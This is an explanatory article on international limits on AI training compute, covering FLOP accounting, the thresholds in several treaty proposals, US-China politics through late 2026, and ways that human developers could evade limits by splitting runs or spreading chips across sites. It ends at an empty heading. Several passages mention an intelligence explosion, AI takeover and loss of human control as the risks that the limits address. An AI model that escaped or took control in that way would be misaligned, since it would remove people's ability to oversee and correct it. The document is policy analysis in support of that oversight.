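# International limits on AI training compute: units, currencies and verification

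## Training compute and the idea of an agreed limit

An international limit on AI training compute would be an agreement among states that nobody under their jurisdiction will train an AI system with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several such agreements since 2023, and in 2026 the broader idea of slowing the most advanced AI work reached heads of government. No international limit is in force as of December 2026.

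### Training runs, FLOP and FLOP/s

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. At first the weights hold arbitrary values and the network produces nonsense. During training, a computer passes text, images or other data through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is this whole process, from the first adjustment to the finished model. It is the most computation-intensive part of AI development, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and the amount of computation it needs depends mainly on the design of the network, the number of weights, the volume of data, how often the developer reuses that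 data, and the training method.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total FLOP that a developer uses to produce it. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a data centre works, and it relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. A slow cluster that runs for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one that runs for a month.

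Because data centres mix chips of different makes and ages, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip from 2022) that would give the same performance. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* describes a planned US export rule that would cover foreign data centres offering more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The news site TechCrunch put that threshold at roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips. That works out to about 16,000 units per chip, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. The newer H200 scores the same as the H100 on this measure, although it has more memory and finishes some jobs sooner, so an H100-equivalent reflects only the kind of performance being compared.

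The largest published estimate of training compute, as of September 2025, was about 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Real workloads reach only part of a chip's theoretical peak, a share engineers call utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable figure for illustration, 100,000 H100s would need about 145 days to perform 5×10^26 operations. A data centre of 750 H100s, the planned export threshold, would need about 53 years. The Grok 4 estimate is now more than a year old, and there appears to be no published estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, meaning the most capable models whose developers keep the weights private. The largest runs to date may well be bigger.

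Developers pay for runs of this size because bigger runs have tended to produce better models. Deep learning took off around 2010–2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processors, and since then general performance has improved fairly predictably as developers applied more compute. Researchers call these patterns of improvement scaling laws. The basic reason for them is that a larger network can represent more patterns and more data gives it more patterns to find, and both require more operations.

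However, some researchers object that scaling laws summarise past observations and have no deeper theory behind them, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in their review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Compute is also not the only route to better systems. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as their predecessors. They add that some specialised systems perform impressively in narrow domains with far less compute than frontier models use.

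### Why treaty drafters look to compute

Ideally a treaty would limit dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can yet measure them well. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluations, the tests that developers and government institutes run on models, as an immature science. Small changes in a test's wording can change the result considerably, and no tester can anticipate every way a system might do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Evaluations also can't begin until there is a model to test. A developer knows roughly how many chips a training run will use, and for how long, before the run begins. A regulator can therefore ask for the expected total compute before there is a model to steal, release or lose control of.

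Compute is also attractive as a target for limits because it depends on physical chips, whereas training data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. A large run needs thousands of chips in one place or a few places, along with a great deal of electrical power, which makes it hard to hide. The chips' owner can deny others the use of them. Very few firms can produce them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Sastry and colleagues call these properties detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain, and they argue that no other input to AI offers the same control.

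It is less clear how long the last of these properties will survive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200 while it tries to build its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind, though a US official defending export controls has an interest in saying so. If a second supply chain matures, an agreement that counts chips at the factory will need to include Chinese factories.

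A more basic weakness is that the argument for regulating compute rests on two correlations, either of which can fail in a particular case. More compute tends to mean more capability, and more capability can mean more risk. But a small model trained on the biology of pathogens might be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertising copy. Many researchers therefore treat a compute figure as a first filter for picking out models worth examining, rather than a measure of danger.

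### Limits, monitoring thresholds and money

A treaty can use a compute figure as a limit or as a monitoring threshold. A party may not exceed a limit, or cap. A run above a monitoring threshold remains lawful, but the developer must declare it, obtain a licence for it or accept supervision. The best-known compute figures in law so far have been monitoring thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26.

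Drafts for international agreements often combine limits with monitoring thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues propose a threshold above which auditors examine the model and a network of national safety institutes may halt its development. Other proposals add a higher figure above which only a joint international laboratory may train models, and sometimes a still higher one above which nobody may. The figures in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10^21 to a few times 10^25 FLOP, all below the estimate for Grok 4. Limits set at these figures would ban runs of a size that at least one company seems to have completed already, while monitoring thresholds would require such a company to report and submit to checks.

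Drafters can also set a monitoring threshold more cautiously than a limit, because a threshold that is too low only creates paperwork for harmless projects, while a limit that is too low prevents useful models from being built.

A spending limit caps money instead of operations, so the amount of computation it allows depends on prices. At 40% utilisation, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million H100-hours. If an H100 rented for $2 an hour in one country and $3 in another (prices assumed for illustration), the run would cost about $700 million in the first and a little over $1 billion in the second. A cap of $800 million would then permit the run only in the first country. If rental prices halved, the same cap would allow twice as much computation. A FLOP limit avoids both problems, but it becomes less restrictive in practice as developers learn to do more with each operation.

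### The political position in December 2026

Much of the recent discussion uses the word "pacing". In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not specify a limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear in a country or in the world. A compute limit is one way to do that.

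On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump quickly rejected a slowdown, saying America had to stay ahead of China, and that Amodei conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might not be achievable.

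Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that in late September the White House announced the two governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng had already led a first round in the United States that month. They agreed on a channel for warnings about major AI incidents, and the two sides later set the next round for 27 November. Published reports do not make clear whether that round took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the incident channel or what would count as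 a reportable incident.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks contains this. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", while VOA quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. None of these accounts mentions a ceiling on training compute.

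A separate French-led declaration, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", commits its signatories to share information about risks and give early warning of serious incidents. Its supporters include the governments of Canada, France, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* stresses that the declaration is non-binding. Neither the United States nor China had signed it when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* was published. This declaration, too, seems to contain no limit on compute.

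There is some public and political support for going further, though it is still far from producing a treaty. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, cites an AP-NORC poll from about the start of October which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. One member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

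### Arguments for and against a limit

The main argument for a limit is that it would give people time to make AI systems safe. Some experts believe that humans could lose control of advanced AI, with outcomes as bad as extinction, while others consider this unlikely or remote. If evaluations cannot certify a model as safe, each large jump in scale carries a risk that nobody can measure in advance. Slower growth would let researchers study one generation of systems before the next arrives. On this view, the agreement needs to be international because a state that waits alone fears falling behind, and Scholefield and colleagues warn that such competition can lead to neglect of safety. However, a ceiling on FLOP would not by itself require anyone to use the extra time for safety research. Lifland and colleagues, who write mainly about domestic rules, would therefore also require companies to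 devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, to safety work and to publish the results.

But a limit would also forgo whatever good the larger models would have done in medicine, science and ordinary business. Trump has said that he is open to "reasonable" rules but not to ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The loss is probably smaller than that implies, because a cap on new training leaves existing models in use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% of the company's compute serves customers. The remaining loss comes from waiting for better models. It grows with every year a limit lasts, and no one can estimate it with any confidence because it depends on the abilities of systems that do not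 yet exist.

Another objection is that a limit would reward whoever breaks it. A state that trains in secret while its rival complies gains a greater advantage than it would in an open race. Trump's view that "whoever wins SI wins" makes the problem worse, because a government that believes this may refuse a treaty over even a small chance of undetected cheating. josefely argues on similar grounds that a slowdown by one country alone does not work. Lifland and colleagues disagree, at least for now. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American algorithms, so they think a slower American frontier would also slow China. This seems plausible for as long as China depends on American work. It applies much less to a rival with an equally strong research programme, where the objection can only be met by verification good enough to expose a violation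 before the violator benefits from it.

The last major worry is that a limit would concentrate power. An authority that enforces it by seeing who is training what, and stopping them if necessary, would hold a good deal of power over companies and states. Reserving the largest runs for one international laboratory would concentrate power further, since whoever controls the laboratory would control systems that nobody else may build. Sastry and colleagues broadly favour governing compute, but list centralisation and threats to privacy among its dangers. They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of the rules and placing procedural safeguards on the rest. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the absence of a limit also concentrates power, in the few companies that can afford runs of 10^26 FLOP and more. How far an agreement would shift that balance depends a good deal on its details,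 above all on who grants exemptions and who oversees the inspectors.

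## What exactly is limited: runs, chips, speed or shares

An agreement to limit training compute has to name the quantity that it restricts. Proposals and past rules contain five candidates:

- A run limit caps the total FLOP that a developer may spend on training one model.
- A speed limit caps the FLOP/s of a data centre or a cluster of connected chips, whatever the owner uses it for.
- A holding limit caps the number of chips that anyone may keep in one place without inspectors watching them.
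- A country limit caps the number of chips that a country may import or own.
- A share limit caps the fraction of a company's computing that may go into making its models more capable.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has a theoretical speed of about 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it performs about 1.3×10^26 operations in a year. A run limit of 10^27 FLOP would let the owner use the whole data centre to train one model for nearly eight years. A speed limit of 10^18 FLOP/s would forbid the owner to operate it at all. Under a holding limit the owner could operate it once inspectors were stationed there, and under a country limit its chips would use up part of the national allowance. A share limit would let the owner run every chip, but only some of them could work on new models.

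### Limits on a training run

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states prohibit AI systems above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate developers above a "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. The prohibition would cover possession and use as well as development, so states would have to withdraw existing models above the moratorium threshold. It would apply to armed forces as well as companies. The parties would review the threshold at least once a year.

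*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but it would allow people to keep using existing models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limits low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they think a limit set too high could do enormous harm. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24, so repeating either run would be illegal.

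A draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same two figures. Its Article IV also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant or improves its reasoning. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, lists the same post-training limit for Scher and colleagues.

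Article IV would require states to report any run in the monitored band, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, to an international agency before it begins, with all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The run could go ahead if the agency had not responded after 30 days, though the agency could extend this period. The agency could also request copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The treaty's executive council could authorise exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and these could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

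Two other plans set the ban a thousand times higher. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for hard caps on the computation used to train AI and on the computation used to run it. Its *Appendixes* set the training cap at 10^27 FLOP and would require developers to register runs above 10^25. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), a plan that aims to hold off the risk of extinction from AI for at least 20 years, uses the same two figures but requires licensing instead of registration. A limit of 10^27 is twice the published estimate for Grok 4, so it would allow a larger run than any on record, while a limit of 10^24 is one five-hundredth of that estimate.

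*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is harder to classify. Koopmanschap and Barten list its proposal as a ban above 10^25 FLOP, and since Raymond Koopmanschap worked on both papers, this is probably what the group had in mind. But in setting out possible thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 only as an example of the "initial ceiling" that regulatory proposals often cite, and they describe the consequence of crossing it as higher scrutiny, which would make it a monitoring threshold. They clearly want to prevent runs above some critical level, but they seem less committed to 10^25 than Koopmanschap and Barten's listing suggests.

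| Proposal | Training ban above | Approval, licence or other duties above | Rule on speed or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | No more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, on one reading | None stated | 10^20 FLOP/s as an example |
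| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Remote permission from 10^18 FLOP/s; inference cap of 10^20 |

### Limits on speed

A speed limit restricts how quickly anyone could break a run limit. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) and ban anything above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s). If the ban applies to each data centre separately, the largest legal data centre would need about eight years at 40% utilisation to reach the plan's run limit of 10^27 FLOP. In one year it could do about a quarter of Grok 4's estimated training compute. The plan is therefore much stricter than its run limit suggests, unless a developer can train one model across several data centres.

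Koopmanschap and Barten list Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s in the same row of their table, but in the *Appendixes* it is a cap on inference, which means running a finished model. Aguirre wants to stop AI systems from operating too quickly as well as from becoming too powerful. For a model that produces output at a steady rate, the inference rate is roughly the speed of the cluster that runs it, so the cap would prevent anyone from using more than about 100,000 H100s for a single stream of output. A data centre twice that size could still legally train models, provided each stayed below 10^27 FLOP.

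Aguirre's hardware rule starts much lower, at 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. A cluster of connected chips above that speed would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which receives data on what the chips have done and grants or refuses further computation. Keep the Future Human also describes granting permission in small instalments, so that withholding the next one switches a model off.

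Chip speed alone is an incomplete measure of what a cluster can do, because chips also have to fetch data from memory and exchange it with one another. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered limits on memory speed and on the connections between chips, but concluded that both were too complex and variable to serve as the main trigger and should be kept for secondary checks.

### Chips outside monitoring

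Inspectors cannot enforce a run limit on chips they do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. Scher and colleagues would apply this by prohibiting concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The rule has to cover rented chips too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that cloud companies often rent customers hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months. That costs up to tens of millions of dollars and is enough for a run of around 10^24 FLOP, which the customer can do without holding any chips. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the cloud company's chips would sit in a monitored facility, where inspectors would have to watch what the customer did with them.

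One reader of the proposal objected that the allowance of 16 H100s is too small. The reader calculated that 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would need about 1,981 years to perform 5×10^26 operations, far longer than anyone expects a ban to last, and argued that the allowance could be larger because runs of that size had not yet caused a catastrophe. If the aim is for an unmonitored cluster to need about 50 years to match the frontier, and better methods reduce the required computation tenfold, the allowance could rise to 64 H100s. Another reader added that 16 chips lack the memory for a frontier run.

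A co-author replied that the disagreement came mostly from the choice of target. The agreement bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would reach in about four years. The co-author also recommended calculating with 8-bit numbers, now that developers have begun to train with them. An H100 processes these about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, which cuts the time to two years.

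The computation needed to reach a given level of ability also falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of about threefold a year and infer that the size of cluster that needs monitoring shrinks just as fast. After six years at that rate, a developer could match a 5×10^26 FLOP run with about 7×10^23 FLOP. Assuming 50% utilisation, 16 H100s could complete that smaller run in under three years, and 64 could complete it in about eight months.

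Whether such progress would continue depends on another part of the agreement, which bans the research that produces it. A limit of 64 chips looks fairly safe if the research ban works, but even 16 may be too many within a decade if it fails. States will find ideas harder to police than hardware, so 16 seems the more sensible starting point, at least for an agreement with a run limit of 10^24, though it would be needlessly strict for one with a limit of 10^27.

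The proposal has a gap that neither side raised. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so an owner could carry out runs that require approval without any inspector present. The drafters would have to raise the monitoring threshold or accept that small clusters will often cross it unseen.

### Chips per country

Arms control treaties have set limits for each country before. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which *If Anyone Builds It* cites as a precedent, limited each signatory to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads. Unlike a warhead, which has one use, the same chip can train a dangerous model or recommend films.

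The AI Diffusion rule, which the US Commerce Department published in January 2025, is the closest any government has come to limiting AI chips by country. It was a US export rule, made without an international agreement. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that it sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners of the United States could buy advanced chips freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced an effective ban. Every other country could import chips up to a cap, set for 2025–2027 at a total processing performance of 790 million per country, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Companies that met strict security conditions could apply for special authorisations. The rule also required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, shortly before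 the caps were due to take effect.

A country that had used its full allowance could have trained a very large model. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s perform 5×10^26 operations in about nine and a half months, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. The cap would have restricted how many such projects a country could pursue at once. It would thus have kept most frontier training in the United States and among its partners, which Rhodium Group identifies as one of the rule's aims. An agreement meant to prevent anyone from training above a certain scale would need a much lower country limit, or a limit on individual runs as well.

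Rhodium Group points out that the tiers also divided the European Union's internal market, with some members in the top tier and others under the cap. A company in a capped member state could presumably have rented computing from an uncapped neighbour.

Renting across borders has since become a major issue between the United States and China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese firms get about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad. For the large clusters that can train the most advanced models, the share is about a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. A limit that counted only the chips on Chinese soil would miss this compute. The US Commerce Department's licensing rule for foreign data centres, issued on 16 November 2026, therefore counts the chips that Chinese companies can use there. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate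 parent is Chinese. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese firms can still rent chips there. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

Drafters of an international limit on each country's chips would have to choose whether to count them by location or by user. Counting by location would let a state exceed its allowance by renting chips abroad. Counting by user would require reliable information about every large customer of every cloud company, including who owns the customer.

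### Shares of a company's compute

A share limit restricts what a company does with its chips, rather than how many it has. Dean and Larsen suggest that, starting in January 2027, a company use at most 15% of its compute for what they call capabilities work. This includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training itself, and the company's own use of its models to help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capability counts in full. Serving customers does not count unless the company later trains on the results. The unit is the GPU-hour, one hour of work by one AI chip, which the company adjusts for chip quality.

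A share limit covers much that a run limit leaves out. Research on a new training method may take thousands of small experiments, each far below any FLOP threshold, and the finished method makes every later run more productive. In Dean and Larsen's example, research with little effect on capabilities gets only 4% of a company's compute when the company is unrestricted, and 11% after the reallocation.

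Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. They say a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to set up a more durable arrangement. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

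The estimate depends on how fast a company's total compute grows. A company that goes from 66%, the starting share in their example, to 15% cuts its capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. If its total compute quadruples every year, its capabilities compute will return to the old level in a little over a year. If the total doubles every year, this will take about two years. From then on, capabilities compute grows as fast as before. A fixed share therefore delays progress only once, and the permitted share would have to keep falling to keep progress slow.

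ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down and keep its lead over China. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so companies that give up a large part of their compute lose less ground than one might expect. This also means that a cap has to be severe to slow anyone very much.

A more serious objection is that chips keep piling up while the cap holds. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this argument against Plan A, one of the more durable arrangements that Dean and Larsen want to follow their own. Forethought expects total compute to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It adopts an estimate from the AI Futures Project, which published Dean and Larsen's proposal, that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five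 times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that might have taken a year would be 25 times faster and take a couple of weeks. If the deal broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and take about a day.

These multipliers extend one rough estimate across four powers of ten, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The underlying worry still seems sound, and it also applies to a share limit. A company using most of its chips to serve customers could switch them to training soon after the cap lapsed. A country limit would address this better because it restricts the stock of chips itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own agreement, which keeps existing chips running under inspection. They think that if states dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country that abandoned the deal might need a decade or more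 to rebuild.

Other pacing proposals change what triggers the limit or what is limited. The think tank IFP would reallocate compute only if automated AI research passed a defined threshold of risk. Lifland and colleagues discuss a cap on the capability of AI systems that companies use to automate research. Because this would limit capability rather than the amount of compute, it would depend on capability tests, whose unreliability led treaty drafters to limit compute instead.

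### Many small runs and slow training

Suppose a developer wants to put 10^25 FLOP into one model under an agreement that bans runs above 10^24. It divides the work into slightly more than a thousand runs, each just under 10^22 FLOP and each starting from the previous run's final weights. If the agreement counts every run separately, the developer does not even have to report them. Each run is also well below the post-training limit of 10^23. Article IV has no rule for adding successive runs together, so the treaty would need one in its definition of a run.

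Aguirre's accounting method would deal with this. In the *Appendixes*, a model's training compute includes every computation that could have affected it. A fine-tuned model (one that a developer has adapted with further training) inherits the total of the model it started from, and a distilled model, which learns from the output of a larger one, inherits the larger model's total. The thousand runs would therefore add up to 10^25. However, trial models that people examine and discard do not count, so a developer could train a hundred variants and declare only the best. Inspectors would also need trustworthy records of where each model came from, and a developer who splits runs to evade a treaty has a strong reason to falsify them.

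A holding limit does not depend on such records. To perform 10^25 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, the developer needs about 800 H100s, however it divides the runs. Under Scher and colleagues' rule, it would have to submit those chips to inspection or spread them over 50 sites. A speed limit has a similar effect, although under *A Narrow Path* the developer could avoid a licence by spreading the chips over about eight sites. A country limit of 50,000 H100s would make no difference to the developer. A share limit would count all the GPU-hours together, so a company would gain nothing by splitting its runs unless it moved some of the work to another firm. Dean and Larsen list compute outside the company among the loopholes that worry them most.

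Someone who trains on only 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass 10^24 FLOP after about five years. The run would then be illegal under a run limit, but no inspector would have seen it. The cluster is too slow to break a speed limit and too small to matter under a country limit. A share limit applies to AI companies and would probably not reach a secret project. Only a holding limit restrains such a person, by determining how long the project takes. With eight chips instead of 16, the run would take ten years.

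In an open race, a model that took five years to train would be obsolete by the time it was finished. Under a ban, everyone else has stopped too, so a patient violator could catch up or move ahead, and could adopt better methods along the way. A violator could also combine slow training with splitting chips across sites. Five sites with 16 H100s each, all below the allowance, could together perform 10^24 operations in about a year. Slow connections between the sites would make this inefficient today, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that new training methods need less communication between chips. A limit on the chips held at each site would therefore also require a limit on each owner's total, and a register of chip sales good enough to show when five small buyers are really one.

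## How the operations in a training run are counted

Any limit stated in FLOP depends on an estimate, because chips do not count the total operations in a training run. Developers can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they were used. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines on the AI Act.

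### Counting from the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the network multiplies every parameter it uses (a parameter is, near enough, another name for a weight) by some number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter. Working backwards from the error to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, so each training token costs about six operations per parameter:

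training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them to process each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6×10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

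The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calculates the effect for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained the model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on passages of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25, a gap of about 6%. The gap would matter more if developers began to train mainly on very long texts.

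### Counting from the hardware

The second method needs no information about the model:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower connections to other chips but the same peak speed, about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.788 million H800-hours for all of training. At peak speed, the chips would have performed about 9.9×10^24 operations in that time. The first method gives 3.3×10^24, which implies utilisation of about 33%. Excluding the 124,000 hours that DeepSeek spent on later stages raises this to 35%, since the first method counts only the 14.8 trillion tokens used in pre-training.

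A utilisation of about a third is normal. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training usually achieves between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. The two methods agree here only because the utilisation was chosen to make them agree. An inspector who knew only the chips and the hours would have to guess the utilisation, and the usual range gives estimates from 2×10^24 to 6×10^24 FLOP. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. For DeepSeek-V3 that would give about 5×10^24 FLOP, 1.5 times the first method's result.

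Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail to apply both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers should report both figures and that regulators should use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two figures. For DeepSeek-V3, estimates of 3.3×10^24 and 5×10^24 operations would give about 4×10^24.

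The better method depends on what the rules require. The hardware method counts every operation on the developer's own chips, whatever the training technique, and reveals little about the model's design. But it cannot separate two jobs that share a chip, and it misses work done on another company's chips, such as when the developer pays to use a closed model. The model-based method can assign operations to each stage of training, but the developer must disclose details of the design and data that it may regard as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation if the rules do not require a separate count for each technique.

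### Number precision

Chips can handle numbers at different levels of precision. A 16-bit number takes twice as much memory as an 8-bit one and records a value more exactly. The H100's peak speed is roughly 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, double its peak at 16 bits.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for V3 with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation was about 17% when measured against the chips' 8-bit peak speed, compared with 33% against the 16-bit peak. Both calculations give the same total, but an inspector who combined the 8-bit peak with the 33% figure would get 6.6×10^24 FLOP, twice the right answer. With the 8-bit peak and the usual utilisation range of 20% to 60%, the estimate runs from 4×10^24 to 1.2×10^25 FLOP, so the inspector could not rule out that the model had crossed the EU threshold. A declaration of chips and hours is of limited use unless it also states the precision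 and the utilisation measured against the peak speed at that precision.

Precision also determines how quickly a small cluster can reach a limit. Scher and colleagues would leave a cluster of 16 H100s unmonitored and set an approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, that cluster would reach the threshold in about a week with 8-bit numbers and about two weeks with 16-bit numbers. The group's cost estimates assume 8-bit training at the same utilisation.

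Under the European Commission's guidelines, all operations count equally, whatever their precision. A developer can use low precision to perform the same number of counted operations in half the chip time, but not to perform more operations under a run limit.

Total processing performance, the score in the US export rules, gives longer numbers more weight:

total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length

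The H100 scores about 15,800 at 16 bits (989 × 16) and the same at 8 bits (1,979 × 8). Weighting by bit length suits a limit on chips, because otherwise a chip's score would double when its owner switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. It suits a limit on training runs less well, because if a treaty gave an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, a developer could perform twice as many operations by halving the precision. Erben and colleagues report that at equal FLOP a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. If the same holds between 16 and 8 bits, the discount would let developers train considerably better models without exceeding the limit. Counting all operations equally therefore seems better for training runs, even though it makes 8-bit training cheaper.

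Some experimental networks replace most multiplications with additions of very short numbers. Erben and colleagues calculate that for one such design, BitNet, the factor of 6 in the first formula might fall to as little as 0.16. A run that would ordinarily count as 10^25 FLOP would then count as less than 3×10^23. But they derive the 0.16 from the energy the operations consume, so a treaty that adopted it would limit something closer to electricity use than to the number of operations. A treaty would also have to state whether operations on whole numbers count, since FLOP strictly refers only to floating-point arithmetic.

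### Which stages of training count

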